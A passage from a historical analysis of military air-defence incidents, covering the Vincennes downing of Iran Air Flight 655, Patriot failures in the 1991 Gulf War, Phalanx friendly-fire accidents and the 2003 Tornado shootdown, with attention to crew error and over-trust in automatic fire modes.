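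A less heavily censored copy of Fogarty's report partly supports Crowe. It quotes the standing operation order for U.S. ships in the region: "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." The order's number, 4000-85, suggests that it dates from 1985, although the quoted sentence could be a later amendment. In either case, the emphasis on using the authority to fire first was new.

Two other instructions in the same copy increased the danger to airliners. Under one, ships were to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The other identified the most serious threat as a suicide attack, probably by a craft that would seem to behave normally until the last moment. Ships were therefore to presume that an airliner leaving Iran was an enemy, and its normal flight behaviour would not fully remove that suspicion.

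The rules required a ship to positively identify an aircraft before firing on it, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. Under that exception, a captain had to infer intent from a track on a screen.

### The gunboat fight

Vincennes, commanded by Captain Will Rogers III, reached the Gulf in late May 1988 and had not been in combat before. On 25 June Iran moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. American intelligence also warned of a possible attack over the Fourth of July weekend. The message Vincennes received about the F-14s described them as a greater threat to allied aircraft but did not mention ships.

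Early on 3 July the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery saw thirteen gunboats of Iran's Revolutionary Guard near merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Vincennes went to help and sent its helicopter ahead. At 06:15 GMT the helicopter's crew reported that gunboats had fired at it. The two warships approached, some of the boats turned towards them, and Rogers asked for permission to shoot. His superiors first asked whether the boats were leaving. Vincennes replied that they were closing, and the ships opened fire at 06:43.

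During the fight, Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters. The less censored copy records this in a single line, which the first public release left out. The rules allowed a ship to follow attackers into those waters only while they still posed an imminent threat. Meanwhile, the ship's radio warnings to aircraft described it as operating in international waters.

At 06:50 one of the cruiser's two main guns jammed with a round in the barrel. To keep the other gun pointing at the boats, the officer directing the fight turned the ship hard at 30 knots. The turn knocked books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information centre, the darkened room from which the crew directs combat.

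### Seven minutes

Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas at 06:47, four minutes after the shooting started and 27 minutes late. The control tower had previously warned airlines about fighting, but did not warn this crew. The flight's airway was 20 nautical miles wide, and Vincennes was fighting about a mile from its centreline.

Tapes from the ship's computers allowed investigators to reconstruct the flight almost second by second. The distances are in nautical miles.

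| Time (GMT) | Airliner on the ship's tapes | In the combat information centre |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away at 900 ft | Radar detects it; an operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 ft | First radio warning, on the military distress frequency |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 ft | An operator sees a military IFF code and announces a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 ft | The ship tells its task force commander that it means to fire at 20 miles |
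| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 ft | Rogers holds fire; the warnings continue |
| 06:53 | 15 miles, 11,000 ft | Operators begin to report that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles, 12,400 ft | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 ft | The first of two Standard missiles leaves the launcher |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 ft | The first missile hits |

The official figures for the time available differ slightly. Crist put seven minutes and five seconds between detection and the decision to fire. Fogarty's timeline gives seven minutes and eight seconds between detection and the missile's impact. The missile hit 38 seconds after Rogers turned the key, which would put the decision about six and a half minutes after detection. By then Rogers had known about the aircraft for roughly four minutes (three minutes and 40 seconds according to Fogarty), and Crist thought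 that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

Rogers showed some restraint. The task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, had agreed that Vincennes could fire if it warned the aircraft first. But when the airliner was 20 miles away, Rogers waited because the ship had detected none of the radar signals he would have expected from an attacking fighter. Waiting gave the crew about 95 more seconds, the time the airliner took to fly from 20 miles to 10 at 380 knots, but the information that reached Rogers got worse during that time.

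At about 06:51, one officer watched the track climbing slowly, jumped up and called out that it was a possible commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Nobody else in the room questioned the F-14 label.

### Why nobody answered the warnings

The airliner's failure to answer radio warnings counted heavily against it. Vincennes warned it repeatedly on two distress frequencies, one military and one civil. Airliners do not normally listen to the military one, on which the ship addressed an "Iranian fighter" and later an "Iranian F-14". On the civil frequency it addressed an "unknown aircraft" and gave a course, a speed and, in one case, a position. Fogarty found that such warnings did not make clear which aircraft a ship was calling. He also thought the pilots were probably not listening, because they were busy with the climb and already talking to air traffic controllers.

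Crowe was harsher, calling the airliner's failure to monitor the distress frequency and respond "significantly negligent". The evidence favours Fogarty's more cautious view, because even a pilot who heard the warnings might have thought they were meant for someone else. Obeying a warning could also be dangerous. Four weeks earlier, the frigate USS Halyburton had challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as instructed and nearly collided with another airliner.

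The crew of Vincennes could not easily have asked the controllers about the flight. American ships in the Gulf each had one civil-band radio, tuned to the distress frequency, and changing its preset channels could take an hour or more.

Fogarty recommended rewording the warning to begin with the aircraft's transponder code, which a pilot would recognise at once. Crist rejected the change because he considered a revised warning already in use adequate.

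### Who fired

The Fogarty report does not name the Aegis setting that the crew was using. The section on the ship's doctrine statements is blank in the first public release, and its first item is still blacked out in the less censored copy. The legible items cover matters such as transponder queries, alerts and identification, and none of them is an instruction to fire.

Records of the crew's button presses nevertheless establish that the crew, rather than the computer, fired. Between 06:52 and 06:54, the missile system supervisor pressed a button more than 20 times to request a guidance radar. The computer rejected each request because the ship's anti-air warfare coordinator had not finished authorising the engagement. He kept pressing "engage" without choosing a weapon, and the console kept prompting him to select one.

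Rogers turned the key at 06:54:05. Three seconds later the coordinator pressed the right button, for the Standard missile. The supervisor had him confirm the order aloud, then pressed "firing authorize" at 06:54:19. The first missile launched three seconds later.

The ship was therefore operating semi-automatically, since three people had to act before it could fire. An admiral had also agreed to the shot in advance. Rogers's standing orders allowed only him and the tactical action officer to release weapons, so the person who turned the key made the decision to fire.

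The one weapon on board in an automatic mode was a Phalanx gun with hold fire on, so it could not shoot. The ship's other Phalanx was out of order. Even without the hold, the gun's bullets could have reached only about a tenth of the way to the airliner. The setting does offer an answer to Brindel's problem on Stark, because a gun in automatic with hold fire on does not endanger passing aircraft and presumably needs only one order to start defending the ship.

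### What the crew believed and what the tapes recorded

Crowe concluded that Aegis had performed as designed and that its sensor data were accurate. Most of the information that made the aircraft look like an attacker was wrong or misleading, because the crew made errors in interpreting the data and relaying them to the captain.

| | What the crew believed | What the ship's tapes recorded |
|---|---|---|
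| Transponder | A military code linked to Iranian F-14s | Only a code in the mode that airliners use |
| Height | Falling, to about 7,800 ft | Rising throughout, to 13,500 ft |
| Speed | About 445 knots | About 380 knots |
| Position | Straying from the airway into an attack | In the airway, just over 3 miles from its centreline |

The military code probably came from another aircraft, on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The identification supervisor was querying transponders with a separate device, whose listening area did not follow the airliner. He pointed it at the airport as the airliner took off and left it there for almost 90 seconds. Unusual layers of air that morning were carrying radio signals much farther than normal, so the device could have picked up a reply from a parked military aircraft. The code appeared once, and the main Aegis computer never attached it to the airliner. When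 another operator repeated the query, he got only the civil reply. By then the supervisor had announced a possible F-14 over the internal circuit, and someone had typed "F-14" beside the airliner's track on a large display.

Several people also thought they had heard the ship's signals intelligence room report an F-14, but the staff there denied it. Fogarty believed the staff probably had given the first alert, but said it hardly mattered because the rest of the crew acted as if they had.

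When the track first appeared, the supervisor checked the airline timetable, but it listed Flight 655 for 06:20, and nothing was due to leave at 06:47.

### The reused track number

Rogers had another explanation for the false heights and speeds. Ships in the force shared numbered tracks over a data link. Vincennes at first reported the airliner as track 4474, while USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, reported it as 4131. The computers correctly merged the two tracks and kept Sides's number.

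About three minutes later the British destroyer HMS Manchester assigned the discarded number, 4474, to a friendly military aircraft more than 100 miles away over the Gulf of Oman. An operator on Vincennes who called up the old number would have seen data for the wrong plane. The tapes show that one operator called it up for five seconds at 06:52. The military aircraft was flying at 448 knots, very close to the speed that several crew members later gave for the airliner.

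In *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), Kristen Dotterway, a U.S. Air Force captain at the Naval Postgraduate School, sided with Rogers. She used regression and correlation to compare the recorded data with witnesses' recollections, and interviewed Rogers. She concluded that the crew had failed to tell two aircraft apart and that stress mattered less than Fogarty had thought.

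Fogarty had ruled out a related fault, in which one number refers to two aircraft at once, but that does not exclude an operator typing an old number. The timing is a stronger objection to that explanation. The system dropped the distant track 40 seconds after the operator looked at it, so the track was gone by about 06:53:45 at the latest. According to Fogarty, the heights that reached Rogers were correct until about then. Unless the false reports began earlier, as some witnesses remembered, the second aircraft can explain the wrong speed better than the wrong height. It may not be possible to settle the question, because investigators could not recover what Rogers and his two closest advisers had called up on their own consoles.

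### Height on the displays, and "scenario fulfillment"

Rogers and his advisers sat in front of four large screens that showed each track's position, course and speed, but could not show its altitude in real time. Altitude appeared only as a number on a small read-out at each console. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to read the number, remember it and read it again later.

In the last minute, nobody near the captain checked the aircraft's altitude on a read-out. Rogers was watching the gunboats, and he habitually left the read-outs to operators he considered better trained to use them. His air defence adviser had a read-out directly in front of him but repeated what he heard over the circuit, and later testified that he had trusted people he knew to be reliable. Crist thought that a quick glance would have exposed the mistake. Even one reading should have raised a doubt,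 since it would have shown about 12,000 ft.

The reports that the aircraft was descending came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed on track data, although his own read-out must have shown it climbing. He feared that the fight with the gunboats was distracting the officers from the aircraft, so he updated them at every pause on the circuit, and was shouting by the end.

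Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain this. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is already sure what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. The coordinator was certain that an F-14 was attacking, and an attacking aircraft would probably dive.

The crew had reasons to expect a fighter. In the month before, American ships in the Gulf had issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. But more than 1,000 airliners a week crossed the region, nearly all unchallenged, so crews could learn little from the challenges about how common airliners were.

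"Scenario fulfillment" describes what happened well but is hard to prove. The two specialists arrived after the hearings had closed, and Fogarty also offered simpler possibilities. The coordinator may have been calling out the distance, which was falling, while his listeners took the numbers for altitudes. Or he may have misread one figure as the other.

Witnesses' memories made the evidence less reliable. Several remembered a height of 7,800 ft. The airliner climbed through that height at about 06:51, shortly before Vincennes fired, and fell through it again 33 seconds after the missile struck. Fogarty concluded that one supervisor was remembering the fall.

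Rogers's arrangement of his team removed a check that might have caught the error. He had moved his best air defence officer to the seat beside him, where the officer also had to talk to headquarters by radio. A less experienced officer took over as anti-air warfare coordinator. The petty officer thought the new coordinator was weak and, in Fogarty's view, took the lead himself, so that everyone came to accept the petty officer's reports. The internal circuit was also overloaded because people who were not meant to be on it had plugged in.

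### The official verdict and its critics

Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently given the information and time he had. He concluded that no negligence or culpable conduct by anyone in the Navy had caused the shootdown, and he recommended no discipline. Crist agreed about Rogers, but sent the air defence adviser a private letter of censure for failing to check what he told the captain. Crowe objected that the letter could not stay private after so much publicity, and the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn. Crowe also held Iran principally responsible, because its gunboats had started the fight and its controllers had let an airliner fly into it.

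These findings do not settle whether correct information would have saved the airliner. Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied on the Aegis data alone, he might not have fired. Crist thought the final report of descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that either the F-14 label or the reported descent was decisive. He argued that without the label, the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", flying straight at the ship and not answering, and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

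Crowe meant this as a defence of the captain, but it shifts the blame to the orders. If an unlabelled track from Iran that flew towards a warship without responding was enough to justify a missile, any airliner on that route was in danger whenever there was fighting beneath it. Crist seems to have seen the problem, because he said he would correct the instruction to treat all tracks from Iran as assumed enemies.

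The crew of the frigate Sides saw the same aircraft and reached a different conclusion. One sailor judged that it was a regular passenger flight. Another remembered that judgement, and remembered that he and a colleague had reported it to their tactical action officer, who did not recall hearing it. An observer described growing excitement and shouting about a commercial aircraft. The captain judged that the aircraft was no threat because it would not pass close to his ship and was emitting no radar signals, an F-14 had little ability to attack ships, and similar flights had been harmless. He noted its height as 11,000 ft and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol aircraft.

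His reasons are the best evidence that a captain could have held fire, because all but the first applied equally to Vincennes. The argument about the F-14's abilities would hold even if the aircraft had been an F-14. Fogarty found no record of Iranian F-14s bombing ships, although the Navy had warned crews that Iran was adapting its aircraft for such attacks.

The comparison has limits because the airliner was crossing in front of Sides but heading almost directly towards Vincennes, and Sides was not in a gunfight. If the captain of Sides had been wrong, another ship would have suffered the consequences. He judged the aircraft correctly, but his assessment never reached Rogers. Fogarty's timeline does not show him passing it on, although Sides had by then come under Rogers's tactical command.

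In 1989 the frigate's captain, Commander David Carlson, went further, writing in the Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings* that Vincennes had behaved aggressively throughout its month in the Gulf. He objected less to what was done in the last minute before the ship fired than to the decision to pursue the gunboats, which put the cruiser under an airway in the middle of a battle. In 1992 *Newsweek* and ABC News accused the Navy of concealing that the ship was in Iranian waters.

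The official verdict is weaker on that wider question. Fogarty was on the staff of Central Command, which was in charge of American forces in the Gulf, and he was judging a shot that one of its own commanders had approved. He also lacked the airliner's flight recorders and wreckage, which Iran had not provided. It is fair to say that Rogers honestly believed he was under attack and had very little time, but Fogarty gave much less attention to whether Rogers should have been in that position.

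### Better displays and research on stress

Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude directly on the large screens and a way to make the transponder device follow the selected track. Crowe, who had seen a mock-up of the Aegis consoles, also asked for a marker showing whether an aircraft was "ascending" or "descending". He wanted the vital facts about a track in one place, so that a captain would not have to look back and forth between displays. These changes would have directly addressed the errors aboard Vincennes. They offer less protection when the track itself is misidentified, and an Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a U.S. Navy jet in 2024.

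Fogarty's advice on air traffic would have helped less. He wanted Washington to tell Iran that American ships would regard airliners crossing the Gulf to or from Iran as harmless only above 25,000 ft. Controllers had cleared Flight 655 to 14,000 ft for its 123-nautical-mile trip, so it would have remained suspect throughout the flight. Crist rejected this recommendation too, saying that the U.S. was already raising the relevant points through the International Civil Aviation Organization.

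Fogarty also asked the Navy to study how stress affects crews on ships with systems as complex as Aegis, and Crist suggested building measures of human performance into battle simulations. In 1990 the Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers interviewed experienced officers and watched crews work through simulated air defence problems.

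The researchers found that experienced officers rarely weigh several options against each other. An officer usually recognises a situation from a few features and takes the first action that fits. This is fast and generally works, but if the officer misreads the situation, everything that follows from that reading is wrong too. They therefore built a prototype display that showed a track's history and listed the evidence for and against each explanation of it. In simulator trials, crews who used it spent less time asking one another for basic facts and responded sooner to real threats. Crews also did better when they had practised passing on information before anyone asked for it, and when they reviewed their mistakes after each exercise.

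## Growing trust in automatic fire, 1989–2002

While the Navy was studying how a crew could misread a correct display, the Army was coming to rely on Patriot's automatic mode. According to Hawley, the Army had advised units against using the mode when it fielded Patriot in 1984. The 1991 Gulf War made automatic fire against ballistic missiles normal. Over the next decade, the Army gave the crews who supervised automatic fire less training and less time to gain experience.

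### Patriot against the Scuds

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States sent Patriot battalions to Saudi Arabia and then to Israel to defend against Iraqi Scuds. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates government programmes for Congress, reported in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) that Patriot was designed to shoot down aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. Its batteries were expected to move every few hours. But Scuds flew at about five times the speed of sound, and the batteries mostly stayed where they were.

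A Scud travelling at 1.7 km/s covers about 17 km in ten seconds, while a fighter flying at 250 m/s covers 2.5 km. A Scud's flight lasted several minutes, but a battery's own radar could detect only the last part of it. Even Hawley, an early critic of automatic mode, accepts that semi-automatic mode was not enough against ballistic missiles. Crews therefore switched to automatic, and he dates the start of "lethal autonomy" in combat to the first Scud they engaged that way.

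Operators could set which kinds of object the system would intercept, and during the war they set it to intercept ballistic missiles. A friendly aircraft was then presumably in danger only if the system mistook it for a missile. This may have nearly happened. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near-fratricides, which he attributes to classification and identification errors in automatic mode. He gives no dates, units or distances, so it is hard to know how serious they were.

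The share of Scuds that Patriot stopped is disputed. The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), an article on a technology news site, says the first claims were 40–50 per cent and later analysis cut them to 5–10 per cent. It doesn't explain the basis for either range, and Hawley declines to judge the matter. The share is hard to establish partly because Patriot had no built-in data recorder. According to GAO, American commanders also decided against using portable recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them.

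Without recordings, the Army had little hard evidence about its successes and presumably little about the close calls. Even intercepting every Scud would not have shown that the system could tell a missile from an aircraft. Hawley thinks the Army nevertheless came home so pleased with Patriot that it grew complacent and trusted automatic mode more than the evidence justified.

### The Scud that got through at Dhahran

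On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit protecting the air base there, never fired. GAO traced the failure to a rounding error in how the battery's computer handled time.

The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To predict where a missile would be, the computer had to convert that count into seconds, which means multiplying it by 0.1. But 0.1 has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer could hold only 24 binary digits. It cut the number short and lost about 0.000000095 of a second on every tick. After 100 hours the clock had ticked 3,600,000 times:

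3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 s ≈ 0.343 s

When Patriot's radar first detected an object that looked like a Scud, the computer calculated a small region, called the range gate, where a Scud should appear next, and ignored everything outside it. Finding the object inside the gate confirmed that it was a Scud. An error in the time moved the gate away from the missile by the distance the missile flew in that time. GAO's figures imply a speed of about 2,000 m/s, so an error of 0.343 seconds moved the gate by nearly 690 m.

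| Hours since the system was switched on | Time error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Officials in the Army's Patriot project office said the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent. Israeli recordings showed a 20 per cent shift after eight hours, so it would reach 50 per cent after about 20 hours. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours, and its gate had shifted by about five times that limit.

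The office had received the Israeli data two weeks earlier, on 11 February. It corrected the software and released the new version on the 16th, but nobody used the data to work out the 20-hour limit. On the 21st it warned units that "very long run times" could shift the gate. It did not say how long was too long, because officials assumed no one would run a battery for that many hours. The corrected software reached Dhahran on the 26th, the day after the attack. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

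At Dhahran the system failed to engage a real missile, the opposite of a mistaken engagement, and the firing mode made no difference. The computer had not built a track, so an operator would have had nothing to approve or veto. To prevent the deaths, the crew would have needed to know that an empty screen could be wrong, and how many hours the system could run before the screen became unreliable.

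### HMS Gloucester: a missile or an A-6

Early on the same day, the British destroyer HMS Gloucester was off Kuwait with the American battleship USS Missouri, which was shelling Iraqi positions. The British commander's despatch in The Gazette, the government's official journal, records that Gloucester's radar picked up a fast contact leaving the coast 21 miles to the west. In less than a minute, the operations room crew judged it to be a Silkworm, a large anti-ship missile, and fired two Sea Dart missiles, which destroyed it. A contemporary Associated Press report, quoted on the blog Last Stand on Zombie Island, cites a Royal Navy officer as saying the ship fired less than 50 seconds after detection. At 300 m/s, a missile would take about two minutes to cover 21 miles.

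The contact could have been an American jet. A-6 Intruders, carrier-based attack aircraft, had been returning over the same stretch of coast. The psychologist Gary Klein describes the case in *Sources of Power*, his book about how experienced people make decisions. Lieutenant Commander Michael Riley was in charge of the ship's air defence. On his radar, an A-6 and a Silkworm appeared about the same size and speed. The A-6 pilots often had their IFF switched off. The missile flew lower than the jets, but Riley's display did not show height, and a second radar supplied it only late in the engagement.

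Riley said afterwards that he had been sure it was a missile within about five seconds of seeing it. He thought it had accelerated as it left the coast. Klein doubted this, because the radar had not swept past the contact often enough in five seconds for anyone to measure acceleration. Klein's explanation was that the Silkworm flew lower than the A-6s, so radar echoes from the land hid it for longer and it appeared farther out to sea than they usually did. Riley had watched many jets come off that coast, and Klein thought he noticed that something was wrong with the new contact without knowing what it was.

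This explanation is plausible, but people worked it out afterwards, when they already knew Riley's decision was right. His confidence is weak evidence by itself, because the petty officer on Vincennes who kept reporting a descending F-14 had been just as certain. Riley did, however, have a real difference to detect and long practice with the traffic in which he detected it.

Klein (1997), in *Implications of the Naturalistic Decision Making Framework for Information Dominance*, a study for the U.S. Air Force, found that commanders of urban fire crews relied on the same quick recognition that the Navy's stress researchers saw in naval officers. The fire commanders took less than a minute to make more than 80 per cent of the decisions examined. If necessary, they first imagined carrying out the usual response to see whether it would work. Klein also lists "pre-processed data" among the things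 that can stop experienced people from using what they know. If Klein is right about Gloucester, that warning applies to air defence consoles, because a computer that cleaned up the picture and showed Riley a neat symbol might have removed his only cue.

It is less certain that the shot saved Missouri. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*, flares and chaff (clouds of radar-reflecting strips) had confused the Silkworm's guidance, and the missile crossed close behind the battleship before Gloucester shot it down. A Silkworm still flying among a group of ships was dangerous. But if the contact had been an A-6, waiting would not have harmed the battleship, and firing would probably have killed two airmen.

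### Phalanx: the wrong target, or the ship behind it

That afternoon, after Gloucester had left, Missouri came under fire from an American frigate, USS Jarrett. TWZ's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* describes how the crew of another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, saw smoke on the shore and warned that a missile was probably on its way. The smoke came from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up. Missouri launched chaff, which came down between the two ships. Jarrett's Phalanx gun, already in automatic mode, locked on to the chaff and fired, and some of its 20 mm rounds hit the battleship. The Pentagon's list of friendly-fire incidents from the war, GulfLINK's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, includes one involving a Phalanx.

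Someone had set the gun to automatic mode, but no one on Jarrett chose the target. IFF would not have helped, because the gun was firing at a cloud of metal strips, not at Missouri, which happened to be behind the cloud. The gun's simple test of speed and course did not cover what lay beyond the target.

A similar accident, with worse results, had happened in October 1989 during a gunnery exercise off the east coast of the United States. The Phalanx on the amphibious cargo ship USS El Paso hit a target drone. As the wreckage fell towards the sea, the gun fired on it again, and rounds struck the bridge of the assault ship USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer and injuring a petty officer. The usual account does not specify the firing mode, but a gun that fires again on a falling target by itself was almost certainly in automatic.

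These two accidents show that a Phalanx can endanger its neighbours beyond its 1.5 km range. That range is the distance at which the gun can be expected to stop a missile, but rounds that miss, or pass through a cloud of chaff, travel farther.

In June 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6, the type of aircraft Riley had been afraid of hitting. The jet, from the carrier USS Independence, was towing a banner for Yugiri to shoot at during an exercise in the Pacific, in clear weather. According to *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* (Newdick, 2021), the banner was made of radar-reflecting material so that the ship's Phalanx gun could lock on to it more easily, but the crew targeted the jet instead. The jet's engines caught fire and it spun out of control. Both airmen ejected and survived.

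The firing mode is less clear for Yugiri than for Jarrett. By the usual account of the investigation, Yugiri's gunnery officer gave the order to fire before the A-6 was out of the gun's range. If so, a person started the shooting and the gun's radar followed the wrong object. That would make it a poor example of a machine firing on its own, though it would still show that a human order to fire gives little protection if the person giving it has not checked what the gun is tracking.

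### Less training, and warnings that the Army set aside

According to Hawley, the Army reduced both the experience level and the training of Patriot crews after the Gulf War, though he gives no figures. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that inexperienced soldiers tended to fill the key positions in the battery's control station and at battalion headquarters. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for ensuring that soldiers can operate the equipment it buys.) He writes that crews trained for air battles much as they trained to set up the equipment, by repeating set routines until they had mastered them. Evaluators then tested the same routines, so a crew could pass without showing that it could handle an ambiguous track.

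Crews also learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question". A British military inquiry into one of the 2003 shootdowns, quoted in The Register, described Patriot training in nearly the same words as Hawley.

The Army could have known that this trust was misplaced, because a series of operational tests had indicated that Patriot's automated engagement logic sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and neither training nor written procedures covered it, so crews went on believing that the system would not mistake an aircraft for a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a battery's radar. The Army assumed that operators would catch the computer's mistakes, but according to Hawley, no one ever tested whether they could.

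Hawley also criticises his own profession, human factors. As Patriot became more automated, human-factors specialists kept assessing it as if operators still controlled it by hand. They examined switches and symbols and gave users questionnaires, which work badly when users do not know what they are missing. When tests showed that crews were struggling, officials usually dismissed this as a training problem to fix later, and mostly never fixed it. Hawley's team later reviewed the human-factors documents on Patriot and found no mention of Vincennes, although specialists had discussed that case widely.

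From roughly the late 1990s, systems such as Patriot had to operate under "positive human control", but nobody clearly defined the phrase, and the rule did little to help. Hawley says that officials and developers treated the requirement as met if someone was at the console. In his view, a system whose crew lacks adequate training is in practice fully automatic, even if its controls allow the crew to intervene.

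He had urged caution in 1992, while working on automation in command and control at Fort Bliss, the home of the Army's air defence school. He had read the research on people and automation and concluded that the Army would run into trouble if it kept using Patriot in automatic mode. He argued this to the people developing the system and its training but did not persuade them. He then wrote an unpublished paper, "The Human Side of Automation: Lessons for Air Defense Command and Control", which summarised the research and applied it to their work. His project ended later that year, and he moved to other work.

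He says many of the hazards of automation he now lists, such as fading vigilance, were already known by then. He also warns that supervising a system often takes more training than running it by hand. Many people at the time believed that automation reduces the need for skill, and the Army's cuts after 1991 were consistent with that belief.

About twelve years later, a warrant officer who had helped investigate the 2003 shootdowns told Hawley that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". Hawley himself reported this praise, and the paper had given a general warning about inattentive operators rather than predicting a particular accident. The warning from the operational tests was more specific.

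## The Patriot shootdowns in Iraq, March and April 2003

The invasion of Iraq began on 20 March 2003. Over the next two weeks, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, and an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the jet. In the first shootdown, a crew fired on the Tornado after the computer had labelled it a missile. In the second, nobody seems to have meant to fire. An officer ordered a battery to make its launchers ready, and the battery, which was in automatic mode, launched two interceptors.

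No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, asked in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all. Patriot had classified both aircraft as missiles, so the crews did not think they were firing at aircraft, and a ban on doing so would not have prevented the shootdowns.

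### False missiles before the invasion

Some Patriot soldiers knew before the war that their screens could be wrong. Riggs, a television reporter, was living with the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery (5-52) in Kuwait at the time. In *Blue On Blue* (2004), he described seeing soldiers in the battalion's operations centre watching the symbol of an incoming ballistic missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

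More often, the radar showed missiles where there was nothing. Soldiers told Riggs that they had never seen such tracks before they came to Kuwait. An officer wrote daily reports about them, and the battalion's commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon's representative. The company's trainer could not make the system reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise recognising them. A battery in Jordan had met the same problem earlier, but according to a later internal Army briefing, nobody had told the Patriot units in Kuwait supporting the Marines.

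Hawley's description of crews who trusted the system without question therefore does not fit every unit. This battalion had learned to doubt its screens but had no reliable way to tell a false missile from a real one. After another battery shot down the first Iraqi missile on 20 March, a soldier in its control station told Riggs that he had wondered whether the missile was real.

### The Tornado, 23 March

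The main source on the first shootdown is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the findings of a Royal Air Force (RAF) board of inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 ft when a Patriot missile hit it at 02:48 local time on 23 March, killing both the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams. (It was still 22 March in GMT, so sources give both dates.)

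The Patriot crew's main job was to protect ground troops from ballistic missiles, and it was watching for them that night. According to FlightGlobal (2004), the battery had engaged an Iraqi missile the day before and was following up to 50 tracks. Then a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an IFF query, received no reply and fired. Its rules of engagement allowed it to fire at such a missile in self-defence.

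Patriot's computer recognises anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight path and lack of an IFF reply. The battery's criteria covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent towards its base. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. A senior RAF source told FlightGlobal that many coalition aircraft could have met the criteria the battery used. Iraq fired no anti-radiation weapons at coalition ground forces during the war, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004).

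The battery was also poorly equipped to discover the mistake. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. That battery had voice and data links to headquarters, but the crew that fired could not see the wider air traffic picture.

The board judged how much several missing safeguards had mattered.

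| What the crew lacked | The board's view |
|---|---|
| A reply to its encrypted IFF query | A reply would have prevented both the classification and the shot |
| A delay before firing | The system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed |
| The wider air picture | The crew would have been more likely to identify the Tornado as friendly |
| Codes for an unencrypted IFF mode | Their absence made the accident more likely |

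It is doubtful that having the codes for the unencrypted IFF mode would have saved the Tornado. All coalition aircraft used this mode, and the battery had not loaded the codes for it, perhaps because of its poor communications. But the board's best explanation for why the Tornado did not respond was a power failure in its IFF equipment. The codes could have saved the aircraft only if that failure left the unencrypted mode working.

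Main and Williams almost certainly did not know that their IFF had failed, because some power failures did not trigger the cockpit warning. Ground crew had tested the encrypted mode before the engines started and found it working, and the navigator checked the switches at the proper times during the flight. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. Crews had a procedure for returning without IFF, but they would use it only if they knew about the fault. The head of RAF Strike Command therefore recommended that every aircraft exchange a test query and reply with a control authority after take-off.

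The Tornado followed the published speeds and heights for returning to Ali Al Salem, but whoever wrote them had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries or the areas their missiles covered.

According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the misidentification on the failed transponder. Central Command found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules and had not been negligent, and nobody was disciplined. The British board agreed that the crew had followed its rules, but counted the rules themselves among eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot battery. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

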